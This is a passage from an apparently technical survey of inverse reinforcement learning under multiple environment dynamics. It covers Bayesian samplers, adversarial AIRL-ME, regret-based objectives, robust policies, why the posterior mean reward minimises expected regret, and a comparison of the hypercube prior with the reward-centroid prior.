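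Fitting the environments jointly is different from learning a reward in each and averaging the results. Nakata tested both methods on two five-by-five grids where the expert heads for the same corner, with wind that sometimes pushes the agent left in one grid and up in the other. A reward learned in either grid alone led to the wrong action in nine of the other grid's 25 squares. The average of the two rewards was wrong in two squares of each grid, because averaging rewards that are feasible in different environments may produce one that isn't feasible in either. The joint reward reproduced the expert's policy in both grids, although it differed considerably from the true reward, with high values across a wide band of squares instead of in a single corner. In 500 further grids with random winds, the joint reward lost 0.00039 on average and the averaged reward 0.00059. Both figures varied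 by about 0.0008 between grids, so the joint reward's advantage was small. Rewards learned in one grid lost more than ten times as much.

### Sampling from the posterior

A Bayesian learner can allow for mistakes by the expert. Nakata and Arai (2019), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Demonstrations of an Expert in Multiple Dynamics*, took this approach to one expert acting under several dynamics. With a Boltzmann expert and a prior $P(R)$, the posterior, in the form that Kleine Buening and colleagues give it, is

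$$P(R\mid D_1,\dots,D_K)\;\propto\;P(R)\prod_{k=1}^{K}\;\prod_{(s,a)\in D_k}\frac{\exp\big(c\,Q^{*}_{R,T_k}(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(c\,Q^{*}_{R,T_k}(s,a')\big)}.$$

The constant of proportionality is an integral over all possible rewards, which is too hard to compute. Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids computing it by taking a random walk through the space of rewards. At each step, the sampler proposes a reward close to the current one and computes the ratio of the proposed reward's posterior probability to the current one's. If the ratio is above 1, the sampler always moves to the proposed reward. Otherwise, it moves with probability equal to the ratio. The constant cancels in the ratio, so it isn't needed. In the long run, the walk visits each reward in proportion to its posterior probability.

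Finding $Q^{*}$ takes the most computation, since it means solving a planning problem for every proposal. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduce this computation with an algorithm called PolicyWalk. It keeps the optimal policy for the current reward and checks whether that policy is still optimal for the proposed reward. The check is quick because the value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward. PolicyWalk replans only if the check fails, starting from the old policy, and a few steps are usually enough. The user also has to supply a prior. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a Laplace or Gaussian prior if most states should have negligible rewards, and a Beta prior if a few goal states should have much higher rewards than the rest.

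With $K$ environments, PolicyWalk may have to replan $K$ times per step. Nakata and Arai (2020), in *Mini-batch Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Dynamics*, draw a few environments at random for each step and average the log-likelihood ratio over those instead of all $K$. They learned rewards from demonstrations in eight windy grids and tested them on 100 others. Drawing one grid per step gave about the same loss as using all eight.

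This shortcut probably works best when the environments resemble each other, as grids with random winds do. Suppose the sampler moves between the true and the shaped reward at the junction, with even prior odds and one demonstrated left turn from each layout. When it draws the original layout, both rewards fit the demonstration equally well, so it always accepts a move from one to the other. When it draws the swapped layout, it almost never moves to the shaped reward and always moves away from it. As a result, it spends a third of its time on the shaped reward, even though the full data give odds of 18 million to 1 against it.

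Another problem is that Ramachandran and Amir, like Nakata and Arai, treat the denominator of the softmax as a constant and keep only the numerator, although the denominator depends on the reward. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $c=1$, adding 1 to the reward in every state raises every action value by 10 and multiplies the numerator for each observed action by about 22,000, but the expert would behave exactly as before. Omitting the denominator therefore biases the posterior towards high rewards in any state the expert could reach, whether or not the expert's choices support them, and using the full softmax removes this bias.

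The known guarantee on sampling speed also applies only when rewards are small enough. For a uniform prior and $|S|$ states, Ramachandran and Amir prove that PolicyWalk comes within $\epsilon$ of the posterior in $O(|S|^2\log(1/\epsilon))$ steps. Nakata's thesis proves the same bound for any number of environments, but with a limit on reward size that is inversely proportional to the total number of observed actions. All three argue that limiting the size is harmless because rescaling a reward doesn't change its optimal policy. But if $c$ stays fixed, shrinking the rewards makes the expert look more random. Under Nakata's condition, the likelihoods of any two rewards can differ by at most a constant factor, however much data there is, so the proof covers only cases where the demonstrations provide little evidence about which reward is right.

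The main practical obstacle is the size of the problem. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces a sampler with much simpler computations at each step, which also make it easy to calculate gradients that guide the sampling. It scales better than PolicyWalk and can handle continuous states. All of these calculations need a model of the dynamics as the expert understood them. If the expert misjudged the dynamics, a correct reward can look unlikely. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by estimating the expert's beliefs about the dynamics together with the reward.

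### Adversarial training in parallel environments

For robots and other systems with continuous states and actions, the learner may have only a simulator of each environment and may have to estimate a single reward instead of a posterior. Kleine Buening and colleagues' AIRL-ME method searches for the reward parameters $\theta$ that maximise the product of the likelihoods under an entropy-regularised expert. It extends adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a 2018 method by Fu, Luo and Levine in which a policy learns to imitate the expert while a classifier (the discriminator) learns to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the expert's.

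AIRL-ME has one policy $\pi_k$ and one discriminator for each environment. The discriminator's estimate of the probability that a transition came from the expert is

$$D_k(s,a,s')=\frac{\exp f_k(s,s')}{\exp f_k(s,s')+\pi_k(a\mid s)},\qquad f_k(s,s')=g_\theta(s)+\gamma\,h_k(s')-h_k(s).$$

All the discriminators share the network $g_\theta$, which is the reward estimate. Each has its own $h_k$, which acts as a shaping potential. Training repeats these steps:

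1. Run each policy in its own environment and record what it does.
2. Train the discriminators to separate these recordings from the expert's, updating the shared $g_\theta$ and the separate $h_k$.
3. Improve each policy by one step, using $\log D_k-\log(1-D_k)$ as its reward. This equals $f_k-\log\pi_k$, which is the current reward estimate plus shaping and a bonus for varied actions.

At the end, the learner keeps $g_\theta$ and discards everything else.

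The formula for an entropy-regularised expert shows why only the reward should be shared. With $\lambda=1$ and a state-only reward, the expert in environment $k$ satisfies

$$\log\pi_E(a\mid s)=R(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T_k(s'\mid s,a)\,v_k(s')-v_k(s).$$

Once a policy imitates the expert perfectly, its discriminator can do no better than chance, which requires $f_k=\log\pi_E$. If outcomes are deterministic, setting $g_\theta=R$ and $h_k=v_k$ satisfies this exactly. If they are random, the match is only approximate, because $f_k$ depends on the actual next state, while the expert's choice depends on an average over possible next states. Each environment needs its own $h_k$ because the value function $v_k$ changes with the dynamics. With a single $h$, the learned reward would have to account for the differences between environments.

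Kleine Buening and colleagues found AIRL and related methods unstable to train, so they averaged their estimates over the last ten rounds. The rewards they learned from several environments mostly transferred better than rewards learned from one. Nakata's thesis develops a similar extension of AIRL for raising the temperature and pressure of an industrial plant under different supply conditions.

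### Should the reward depend on the action?

AIRL-ME learns a reward that depends only on the state. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that the meaning of an action changes with the dynamics, so a reward common to several environments shouldn't depend on the action. In *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020) give a similar reason: the quality of an action depends on the dynamics.

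This is true of an action's long-run value but not necessarily of its immediate reward. Pressing the accelerator, for example, uses fuel on every road. A better argument for state-only rewards is that they leave much less room for potential shaping. The shaped reward at the junction gives 9 for turning right and 1 for turning left, but a state-only reward must give the same amount for both. In general, shaping turns one state-only reward into another only if, in each state, every action leads to the same average potential. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore list state-only rewards as an alternative to a second environment for identifying the reward up to a constant. In the junction example, the restriction leaves a constant and a bonus for being at the junction undetermined, which is the same ambiguity that two layouts leave for an unrestricted reward.

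Restricting the learner to state rewards does harm if the expert cares about its actions, as in this example, where the true reward is for turning left. From the original layout alone, the learner would conclude that the west room is better. After the swap, it would turn right to get there and miss the reward. If it sees both layouts, one demonstration suggests that the west room is better and the other that the east room is. The best compromise values the rooms equally and predicts left turns half the time, while a Boltzmann expert with $c=1$ turns left 73% of the time in both layouts. The learner can at least tell from this mismatch that something is wrong with its model, which it could not tell from one environment.

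Penalties for effort, fuel use and wear are common examples of rewards that depend on the action. One of Kleine Buening and colleagues' own test tasks, a continuous maze, has an action penalty. A state-only reward can't represent this penalty if it varies with the action. Sometimes the designer can add the relevant quantity, such as the amount of fuel left, to the state. Otherwise it is safer to allow rewards on state-action pairs and rely on sufficiently different environments to remove the shaping ambiguity. Nakata's linear program and sampler both allow such rewards.

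### Gradient descent on the experts' regret

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use state-action rewards and obtain a guarantee on how well the result fits the demonstrations. Let $J_k(R,\pi)$ be the value of policy $\pi$ in environment $k$, including the bonus for varied actions. Their method looks for the reward under which the experts' total regret is smallest:

$$\min_{\|R\|_1\le 1}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\max_{\pi}J_k(R,\pi)-J_k(R,\pi_{E,k})\Big].$$

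This is the experts' regret under the candidate reward, whereas transferability concerns the agent's regret under the true reward. The objective is convex because the value of any fixed policy is a linear function of the reward plus a constant. The maximum of such functions is convex, and subtracting another such function leaves it convex. Gradient descent therefore can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

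The gradient depends on the occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state-action pair. At each iteration, the algorithm plans with the current reward in every environment, runs the resulting policies, and measures how often they visit each pair. It then lowers the reward of pairs that the policies visit more often than the experts do and raises the reward of those they visit less often. If the new reward is outside the allowed set, the algorithm replaces it with the nearest reward inside. The final estimate is the average of the rewards from all iterations. AIRL-ME makes similar corrections with neural networks, but its problem is not convex and it makes only a small policy update at each iteration.

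Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every expert is within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal under the learned reward if the following quantities are large enough. The orders of magnitude leave out constant factors:

| Quantity | Order of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations from each expert | $K\log(\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert/\delta)/\hat\varepsilon^2$ |
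| Length of each demonstration | $\log(K/\hat\varepsilon)/\log(1/\gamma)$ |
| Iterations | $K^2/\hat\varepsilon^2$ |

Halving $\hat\varepsilon$ takes about four times as many demonstrations and iterations. Going from two environments to four doubles the demonstrations needed from each expert and multiplies the number of planning problems by eight, because there are four times as many iterations and each requires planning in twice as many environments. The theorem also assumes that the planner is accurate enough and that the true reward lies in the allowed set. It guarantees a good fit in the demonstration environments. How well the reward fits in other environments depends on how much the demonstration environments differ.

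### Learning a robust policy instead

All of these methods require the learner to know or simulate the demonstration environments, and the agent to replan in each new one. If either is impossible, the learner can look for one policy that works under a range of dynamics. Chae and colleagues introduced RIME (Robust Imitation learning with Multiple perturbed Environments) in 2022, which trains such a policy on demonstrations from several environments without estimating a reward. RIME did poorly on most tasks in Kleine Buening and colleagues' tests, perhaps because the test environments differed more from one another than those in the original work.

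Viano and colleagues consider a learner that has access to its own dynamics $T^L$ but not the expert's dynamics $T^E$. It observes only how often the expert visited each state, not which actions the expert took. Standard maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning finds the most random policy that visits each state as often as the expert did. This can produce a worse policy when the dynamics differ. In one of their examples, one action leads to a good state, worth 1 per step, and another leads to a bad state, worth −1. The expert always takes the first action, but in its environment that action fails 10% of the time and leads to the bad state. The learner's action never fails, so it has to choose the bad state 10% of the time to match the expert's visits. With $\gamma=0.9$, this reduces the value of the learner's policy from 9 to 7.2.

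The robust version treats learning as a game between the learner's policy, called the player, and an opponent. At each step, the player chooses the action with probability $\alpha$; otherwise the opponent chooses the action that is worst for the player. The algorithm computes how often this mixture visits each state, adjusts a reward parameter to bring those frequencies closer to the expert's, solves the game again, and repeats. In the example, setting $\alpha=0.9$ lets the opponent's actions account for the expert's 10% of failures, so the player learns to take the good action every time and loses no reward.

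The learner discards the opponent and keeps the player's policy. It also has a reward parameter, but Viano and colleagues don't rely on transferring a reward, because fitting one to reproduce the expert's visits would give a different reward in each training environment. Without knowing $T^E$, the learner couldn't tell which one reflected what the expert wanted.

The method assumes that the expert's dynamics lie within a known distance of the learner's and that some policy can reproduce the expert's state visits. In grid worlds, the robust policy did better than the standard one as the mismatch grew, but sometimes did slightly worse when the expert's environment had little noise. Performance also depends on $\alpha$, and the main comparisons use the best value tried, so a user who has to guess $\alpha$ should expect worse results. Viano and colleagues' general bound on the loss is worse for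 the robust method than for the standard one, so the case for the robust method depends on the experiments and on examples like the one above.

A robust policy makes sense when the agent can't identify its dynamics in time to replan, or when nobody knows the dynamics under which the demonstrations were given. It may also be enough when good behaviour hardly changes between environments. In a simulated swimming task, for example, Kleine Buening and colleagues found that policies copied from the expert transferred better than any of the learned rewards. If the best action changes between environments, as with the swapped doors, an agent that can observe the difference and replan is better off with a learned reward.

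## Why does the posterior mean reward minimise expected regret in every environment at once?

A sampler such as PolicyWalk returns thousands of rewards, but an agent that replans needs only one. It could use the most probable reward or the average of them all. Planning with the average minimises expected regret in every environment at once, even though the average may not match any of the sampled rewards.

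### The proof

We can write a policy's value using its occupancy measure, the discounted frequency of its visits to each state-action pair:

$$d^{\pi}_{T}(s,a)=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a\mid\pi,T),\qquad V^{\pi}_{R,T}=\sum_{s,a}d^{\pi}_{T}(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

The occupancy measure depends on the policy and the environment but not on the reward. For a fixed policy in a fixed environment, value is therefore linear in the reward, and the policy's average value over many rewards equals its value under the average reward. If $P$ is the learner's distribution over rewards and $\bar R=\mathbb{E}_{R\sim P}[R]$ is its mean, then

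$$\mathbb{E}_{R\sim P}\big[V^{\pi}_{R,T}\big]=\sum_{s,a}d^{\pi}_{T}(s,a)\,\bar R(s,a)=V^{\pi}_{\bar R,T}.$$

Substituting this into the Bayesian regret gives

$$\mathrm{BR}_P(T,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{R\sim P}\Big[\max_{\pi'}V^{\pi'}_{R,T}-V^{\pi}_{R,T}\Big]=\mathbb{E}_{R\sim P}\Big[\max_{\pi'}V^{\pi'}_{R,T}\Big]-V^{\pi}_{\bar R,T}.$$

The first term on the right is what an agent would earn on average if it knew the reward. It doesn't depend on $\pi$, so the policy with the lowest Bayesian regret is the one with the highest value under $\bar R$. We computed $\bar R$ without using $T$, so maximising the same reward minimises Bayesian regret in every environment.

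The formula also shows that a policy's Bayesian regret exceeds the minimum by exactly its regret under $\bar R$, so a planner that comes within 0.1 of the optimum for $\bar R$ adds at most 0.1 to the Bayesian regret. Finding the best policy requires solving only one planning problem in each environment, however many candidate rewards there are, but calculating that policy's Bayesian regret requires solving one per candidate, because the formula's first term depends on the optimal value under each.

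In their work on reward centroids, Lazzati and Metelli trace this derivation to Ramachandran and Amir and apply it to an agent whose new environment may also have a different starting state, a different discount factor and a limit on some cost. The proof still works because it compares policies within a fixed set, and that set can contain any policies.

In the four-outcome example with even odds, the mean reward is 3.5 for $u$, 3 for $v$, 2.5 for $w$ and 2 for $x$. An agent that plans with it takes $u$ from $\{u,v\}$, $v$ from $\{v,w\}$ and $u$ from $\{u,w\}$. These choices give expected regrets of 1.5, 1 and 2.5, which are the minimums found earlier for the three menus.

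Planning with the most probable reward can give higher expected regret than planning with the mean. Suppose $R_1$ has probability 0.45, so $R_2$ is more likely. An agent that plans with $R_2$ takes $v$ from $\{u,v\}$ and $w$ from $\{u,w\}$, with expected regrets of 1.8 and 3.15. An agent that plans with the mean reward still takes $u$ from both, with expected regrets of 1.65 and 2.75. Planning with $R_2$ alone ignores that a wrong choice causes more regret under $R_1$.

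If every candidate fits the demonstrations exactly, the mean does too, because the feasible set is convex. This holds for an optimal expert, and for the two noisy models when the expert's policy is visible in every state. With several environments, the candidates, unlike the two rewards that Nakata averaged, lie in the intersection of the feasible sets, which is also convex. With finite data from a noisy expert, possibly none of the candidates fits exactly, and the mean is not guaranteed to fit either.

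### One reward for the worst environment

A learner that has to hand over a single reward $\hat R$ might want to minimise expected regret in whichever environment turns out worst. The posterior mean solves this problem too:

$$\min_{\hat R}\;\max_{T\in\mathcal{T}}\;\mathrm{BR}_P(T,\pi_{\hat R,T})=\max_{T\in\mathcal{T}}\;\min_{\pi}\;\mathrm{BR}_P(T,\pi).$$

No $\hat R$ can bring the regret in any environment below that environment's minimum, so the left side is at least as large as the right. Choosing $\hat R=\bar R$ attains the minimum in every environment, so the two sides are equal. The learner therefore loses nothing by choosing its reward before it knows the environment. This isn't always true under minimax regret. For $\{u,v\}$, for example, an agent that follows one reward can't achieve the guarantee of $12/7$.

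Exchanging min and max relies on replanning, so it fails for an agent that must commit to a single policy in advance, as in the example of the swapped doors.

The mean reward minimises the largest expected regret, but not necessarily the expected value of the largest regret. Suppose the agent will face both $\{u,w\}$ and a new menu $\{y,z\}$, where $y$ is worth 3 under $R_1$ and 0 under $R_2$, and $z$ is worth 0 under $R_1$ and 4 under $R_2$. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are equally likely, the mean reward picks $u$ and $z$. The agent's worst loss is then 3 if $R_1$ is true and 5 if $R_2$ is true, which averages 4. Picking $u$ and $y$ instead gives a worst loss of 0 under $R_1$ and 5 under $R_2$, which averages 2.5. People who will judge the agent by its worst failure might prefer the second plan, although it has a higher expected regret in $\{y,z\}$.

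### Combining rewards that people wrote by hand

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) uses the posterior mean for a related problem. Engineers who tune one reward for many environments often fix the robot's behaviour in one environment and break it in another. In Ratner and colleagues' method, the designer instead writes a separate proxy reward for each training environment, and each proxy has to work only in its own environment. They then infer a common reward from the proxies.

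They assume that a designer tends to write proxies that lead to behaviour with high true reward. If $\xi_k$ is the trajectory that the robot follows when it optimises the proxy for environment $k$, the probability of that proxy is proportional to $\exp(\beta R(\xi_k))$, where $R(\xi_k)$ is the trajectory's total true reward and $\beta$ measures the designer's skill. Multiplying these probabilities together and by a prior gives a posterior over the true reward. The robot samples rewards from this posterior and plans with their mean.

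The posterior mean is better than a direct average of the proxies. If a training environment contains no ice, the designer can give ice any weight in that environment's proxy, and a direct average would include that arbitrary weight. The likelihood depends on a proxy only through the trajectory it produces, so a weight that doesn't affect the trajectory doesn't affect the posterior.

Ratner and colleagues tested the method on 30 people designing rewards for grid worlds and 60 designing them for a robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. In new environments, the posterior mean had on average 69.8% less regret than a single reward tuned for all the training environments, and people took 51.4% less time. Some of the improvement could have come from the inference rather than from the separate proxies, so the researchers also treated the single reward as evidence and planned with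 the resulting posterior mean. The separate proxies still did significantly better.

In a further grid-world experiment, regret was highest when many rewards produced the right trajectory in each training environment taken alone and many produced it in all of them at once. When more rewards fit, the designer's job is easier but the robot faces more ambiguity. All participants saw the trajectory they were supposed to produce, which is a clearer target than most designers have.

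### When the candidates agree

Kleine Buening and colleagues use linearity to show what follows if the maximin Bayesian regret falls to zero. Their Lemma 4.1 says that if

$$\max_{T\in\mathcal{T}}\min_{\pi}\mathrm{BR}_P(T,\pi)=0,$$

then $\bar R$ induces an optimal policy in every environment in $\mathcal{T}$.

To prove it, let $T$ be any environment. The policy $\pi_{\bar R,T}$ has the lowest Bayesian regret in $T$, so its Bayesian regret is zero. Bayesian regret is an average of nonnegative regrets, so the policy must have zero regret under every reward that has positive probability. If the true reward is one of them, the policy is optimal under it.

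This proof covers discrete distributions, but the result extends to continuous ones because the regret of a fixed policy changes continuously with the reward. If the regret were positive at some reward in the support of $P$, it would also be positive at all nearby rewards. Those rewards together have positive probability, so the average regret couldn't be zero.

The lemma requires the true reward to lie in the support, although its published statement leaves this condition implicit. If a learner puts all its probability on $R_1$, its Bayesian regret is zero in every menu because no other reward has any probability. But if $R_2$ is true, the learner will lose 3 in $\{u,v\}$ and 5 in $\{u,w\}$. A sampler that has collected only one reward also gives an estimate of zero, so a low estimate is reassuring only if the samples represent the posterior well.

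The mean is optimal whenever Bayesian regret is zero, but it can also be optimal when Bayesian regret is positive. If $R_1$ is true and the odds are even, the mean reward makes the best choice in $\{u,v\}$, $\{v,w\}$ and $\{u,w\}$. The maximin Bayesian regret over these menus is still 2.5, because the learner can't rule out $R_2$.

With a noisy expert, the learner's Bayesian regret can become tiny but will generally never reach zero. A Boltzmann expert takes every action with positive probability under every reward, so no finite set of demonstrations can exclude a reward that the prior allows. If the prior covers a range of values for every state-action pair, no single policy will be best under all the rewards it allows, wherever the agent's choices make a difference. At the junction, for example, one left turn in each layout gave odds of about 18 million to 1 against the shaped reward. If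 the shaped reward were true, turning left in the swapped layout would lose 17, so the expected regret there is about one millionth.

A bound for small but positive regret is therefore more useful. Suppose the Bayesian regret of planning with $\bar R$ is at most $\varepsilon$ in every environment, and the true reward $R^*$ has posterior probability $p>0$. The true reward contributes $p\,\ell_{R^*}(T,\pi_{\bar R,T})$ to the average, and the other contributions can't be negative, so

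$$p\,\ell_{R^*}(T,\pi_{\bar R,T})\le\mathrm{BR}_P(T,\pi_{\bar R,T})\le\varepsilon\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\ell_{R^*}(T,\pi_{\bar R,T})\le\frac{\varepsilon}{p}\quad\text{for every }T\in\mathcal{T}.$$

The posterior mean is then transferable to within $\varepsilon/p$. We can't improve this bound without further assumptions. In the three menus with even odds, $\varepsilon=2.5$ and $p=0.5$, so the bound is 5, and the agent loses 5 in $\{u,w\}$ if $R_2$ is true.

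The value of $p$ depends on which candidate reward is true, which the learner doesn't know. At the junction, the bound is about one millionth if the favoured reward is true. If the shaped reward is true, $p$ is about one in 18 million and the bound is 17, which is exactly what the agent would lose.

A continuous posterior gives any single reward a probability of zero, so the bound needs a small change. Let $p$ be the probability of all rewards that differ from $R^*$ by at most $\rho$ for every state and action. Changing the reward by $\rho$ changes any value by at most $\rho/(1-\gamma)$, and regret is the difference between two values. The bound therefore becomes

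$$\ell_{R^*}(T,\pi_{\bar R,T})\le\frac{\varepsilon}{p}+\frac{2\rho}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\rho=0.01$, the extra term is 0.2. Choosing a smaller $\rho$ reduces this term but also reduces $p$.

### Risk and new information

Expected regret is risk-neutral. Suppose a robot has to decide whether to cross a kind of terrain that never appeared in the demonstrations. With posterior probability 0.9, crossing is worth 1 more than going around, and with probability 0.1 it is worth 8 less. The mean advantage of crossing is 0.1, so the robot crosses. Ratner and colleagues acknowledge that planning with the mean ignores uncertainty about the reward, and they mention risk-averse planning as an alternative.

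Repeating this gamble doesn't make it safer. Someone who accepts many independent bets at good odds can expect the wins to cover the losses, but these bets all depend on the expert's one true reward. If crossing is a mistake, the robot makes the same mistake in every environment with that terrain. Bayesian regret averages over the possible rewards, while the robot's actual regret depends only on the true one.

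The proof also assumes that the agent learns nothing more about the reward while it acts. Suppose the agent could ask the expert to choose between $u$ and $w$ before making its own choice. An optimal expert's answer would show which candidate is true and reduce the expected regret in $\{u,w\}$ from 2.5 to zero, so asking would be worthwhile if it lowered the agent's reward by less than 2.5. An agent that plans with the mean reward would never ask, because the answer has no value under a single fixed reward.

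### Scale

Adding a constant to one candidate reward doesn't affect a Bayesian's choice, but multiplying one by a constant can change it. With even odds, an agent that maximises the mean reward picks $u$ from the menu $\{u,v,w\}$. If we multiply $R_2$ by 10, the means become 3.5 for $u$, 16.5 for $v$ and 25 for $w$, so the agent picks $w$. An optimal expert would behave the same way under $R_2$ and $10R_2$.

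Putting the candidates on a common scale requires a substantive assumption. If we rescale each one so that its worst outcome is worth 0 and its best is worth 1, we assume that the expert would care equally about getting the best outcome rather than the worst under either candidate. With this scale, $u$ and $w$ both have a mean of 0.5, while $v$ has a mean of about 0.51, so the agent picks $v$. The three ways of setting the scale therefore lead to three different choices from the same menu.

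A noisy expert's choices are evidence about scale if $c$ or $\lambda$ is known. In the menu $\{v,x\}$, a Boltzmann expert with $c=1$ picks $v$ 73% of the time under $R_2$ and more than 99.99% of the time under $10R_2$, so a few dozen choices would distinguish the two rewards. If $c$ is unknown, the choices can't distinguish a careless expert with strong preferences from a careful expert with weak ones, so the prior again determines the scale.

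### Is a uniform prior neutral?

Without specific knowledge about the expert, people often use a uniform prior over all rewards between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli call this the hypercube prior and object that it favours some policies before the expert has done anything.

In one of their examples, an agent in state 1 can stay there or move to state 2, which it can never leave. State 2 has two actions with separate rewards. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, staying in state 1 is best only if its reward is the highest of the three independent rewards, which happens a third of the time. The two deterministic policies that stay in state 1 therefore get a probability of $1/6$ each, less than the $1/4$ they would get if all four deterministic policies were treated equally.

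Lazzati and Metelli's alternative puts limits on values instead of rewards. We can write any reward as

$$R(s,a)=V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')+\Delta(s,a),$$

where $V$ is the optimal value function and $\Delta(s,a)\le0$ is the advantage: the amount by which action $a$ falls short of the best action in state $s$. For a Boltzmann expert, the new prior is uniform over rewards for which $|V|$ is at most $C_1$ and $|\Delta|$ is at most $C_2$. For an entropy-regularised expert, $V$ and $\Delta$ include the entropy bonus.

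Converting values and advantages into rewards multiplies volumes by $|\det(I-\gamma P_\pi)|$, which depends on the policy. For an optimal expert, Lazzati and Metelli cancel this factor by adjusting the limit on $V$ for each policy. Every deterministic policy then has the same volume of rewards, $2^{|S|}C_1^{|S|}C_2^{|S|(|A|-1)}$. For the noisy models, all policies that give every action at least some minimum probability have equal volumes, provided $C_2$ is large enough.

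The posterior mean under this prior, which they call the reward centroid, has a simple formula. The possible values of $V(s)$ are spread evenly around zero, so the terms in $V$ average out and only the advantage remains. A noisy expert's policy determines the advantage exactly. An optimal expert's policy shows that its own action has an advantage of zero, while the advantage of any other action is uniform between $-C_2$ and 0, with a mean of $-C_2/2$. In a state the expert never visits, each action is equally likely to be the best. After shifting and rescaling, the centroids are:

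| Behaviour model | Centroid reward for action $a$ in state $s$ |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 1 if the expert takes $a$ in $s$; 0 if it takes another action there; $1/\lvert A\rvert$ if it never visits $s$ |
| Entropy-regularised | $\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$ |
| Boltzmann | $\log\big(\pi_E(a\mid s)/\max_{a'}\pi_E(a'\mid s)\big)$ |

The formulas for the two noisy models assume that the expert can reach every state. For an entropy-regularised expert, Cao and colleagues left the function $v$ free, and this prior in effect sets it to zero.

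None of the formulas contains the transition function, so a learner can estimate the centroid from recordings alone, without a model of the expert's environment or Markov chain Monte Carlo. Lazzati and Metelli prove that planning with the centroid in the expert's own environment gives a policy that is optimal for the true reward, but this can fail in other environments.

### Rewards that replay the expert's actions

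If a Boltzmann expert's policy is visible in every state, the centroid gives the expert's preferred action a reward of 0 and every other action a negative reward, so always taking the preferred action is optimal under any dynamics. The same is true of an optimal expert that visits every state. Replanning with these centroids therefore copies the expert's preferred actions, and inverse reinforcement learning was meant to improve on such copying.

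The entropy-regularised centroid differs slightly in that it gives a reward of −0.22 to an action the expert takes 80% of the time, and −0.69 to each action in a state where the expert chooses evenly between two. An agent that plans with this reward therefore favours states where the expert was predictable, whether or not the expert liked being there.

Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the effect on a ten-by-ten grid where the agent can press one of four arrows or stay put. In the new environment the arrows work in reverse, so pressing right moves the agent left. Under the centroid's policies, the agent tried to repeat the expert's actions in the squares the expert had visited. When it started outside those squares, it moved to them first. These policies closely resembled one designed to match the expert's frequency of state-action pairs as far as the new dynamics allowed.

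A small version shows how this can go wrong. Suppose an optimal expert moves right three times and then stays in the last square, and the arrows are then reversed. The centroid still gives 1 for pressing right in each of the first three squares, although this now moves the agent away from the last square. With $\gamma=0.95$, an agent in the first square does best by pressing left three times for no reward and then collecting 1 per step in the last square, for a total of about 17.1. With $\gamma=0.7$, that plan is worth only 1.1. The agent can earn about 2.2 by pressing right, which takes it to an unvisited square on the left, then coming back and repeating this forever. It then never reaches the last square, so if the expert wanted to be there, the agent gets nothing the expert valued.

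Lazzati and Metelli compared the centroid with two alternatives in the same grid. Copying the expert's policy and acting at random elsewhere led to what they describe as quite meaningless behaviour, and planning with an arbitrary feasible reward led to behaviour that had little to do with the expert's. The centroid's behaviour looked much more like the expert's. But the simulations don't measure regret under a true reward, so they give no evidence that the expert would want behaviour that looks like their own. Lazzati and Metelli also note that Fu, Luo and Levine had already considered $\log\pi_E$ as a reward and found that it could fail in new environments. That failure was one of the reasons for developing AIRL.

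Repeating the expert's actions is right if the expert cares about the actions themselves, as a dancer cares about the steps, but wrong if the actions were only a means to an end, as they are for most drivers. A demonstration in one environment is consistent with both cases, so the choice between them depends on the prior.

The choice of prior can change which way the agent turns at the junction. Suppose an optimal expert turns left in the original layout, and the agent has no further choices once it is in a room. Under the hypercube prior, turning left, turning right and each step in either room have independent rewards between −1 and 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, the rewards in a room count nine times as much as the reward for the turn, so the most likely explanation for the left turn is that the west room is better. The posterior mean reward is about 0.66 higher per step in the west room than in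 the east room, but only 0.07 higher for the left turn than for the right turn. With the corridors swapped, an agent that plans with this mean turns right to reach the west room. The centroid gives both rooms the same reward and the left turn a higher reward than the right, so an agent that plans with it turns left. Each turn minimises expected regret under the prior used to compute its mean reward.

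For most tasks, the hypercube's conclusion seems more sensible, because people usually act for results that outlast the action. Its supposed bias is also less of a defect than it seems, because a state with two rewarding possibilities is more likely to contain something good than a state with one, if we know nothing else about them. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, for an optimal expert, the hypercube treats all deterministic policies equally on average if the transition function is drawn uniformly at random. This kind of neutrality is arguably more relevant to a reward that has to work in many environments.

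Lazzati and Metelli's own prior is neutral only in the environment where the expert acted. In one of their examples, with $C_1=1$, $C_2=2$ and $\gamma$ close to 1, it gives two policies equal weight in the demonstration environment and odds of 2 to 1 in another. The prior also can't represent beliefs about what the expert wants, because it depends on the demonstration environment and those beliefs shouldn't depend on where we watch the expert. Lazzati and Metelli accept this and describe the prior as a mathematical tool rather than a belief. But a learner that has watched the expert in several environments then has no obvious choice of prior.

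A single demonstration from an optimal expert in the swapped layout would determine what to do at the junction under either prior. If the demonstration environments differ enough to identify the reward up to a constant, every prior that allows the true reward leads to the same policies.

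## How is a worst-case choice made when no prior can be trusted?

After one demonstration at the junction, the prior determined which way the agent turned in the swapped layout. When no prior can be justified, the agent can plan as if an opponent will see its policy and then pick the worst reward that the demonstrations allow. This is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Algorithms for such games can find worst-case policies, though some versions of the problem are much harder than others.

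### A game against the reward

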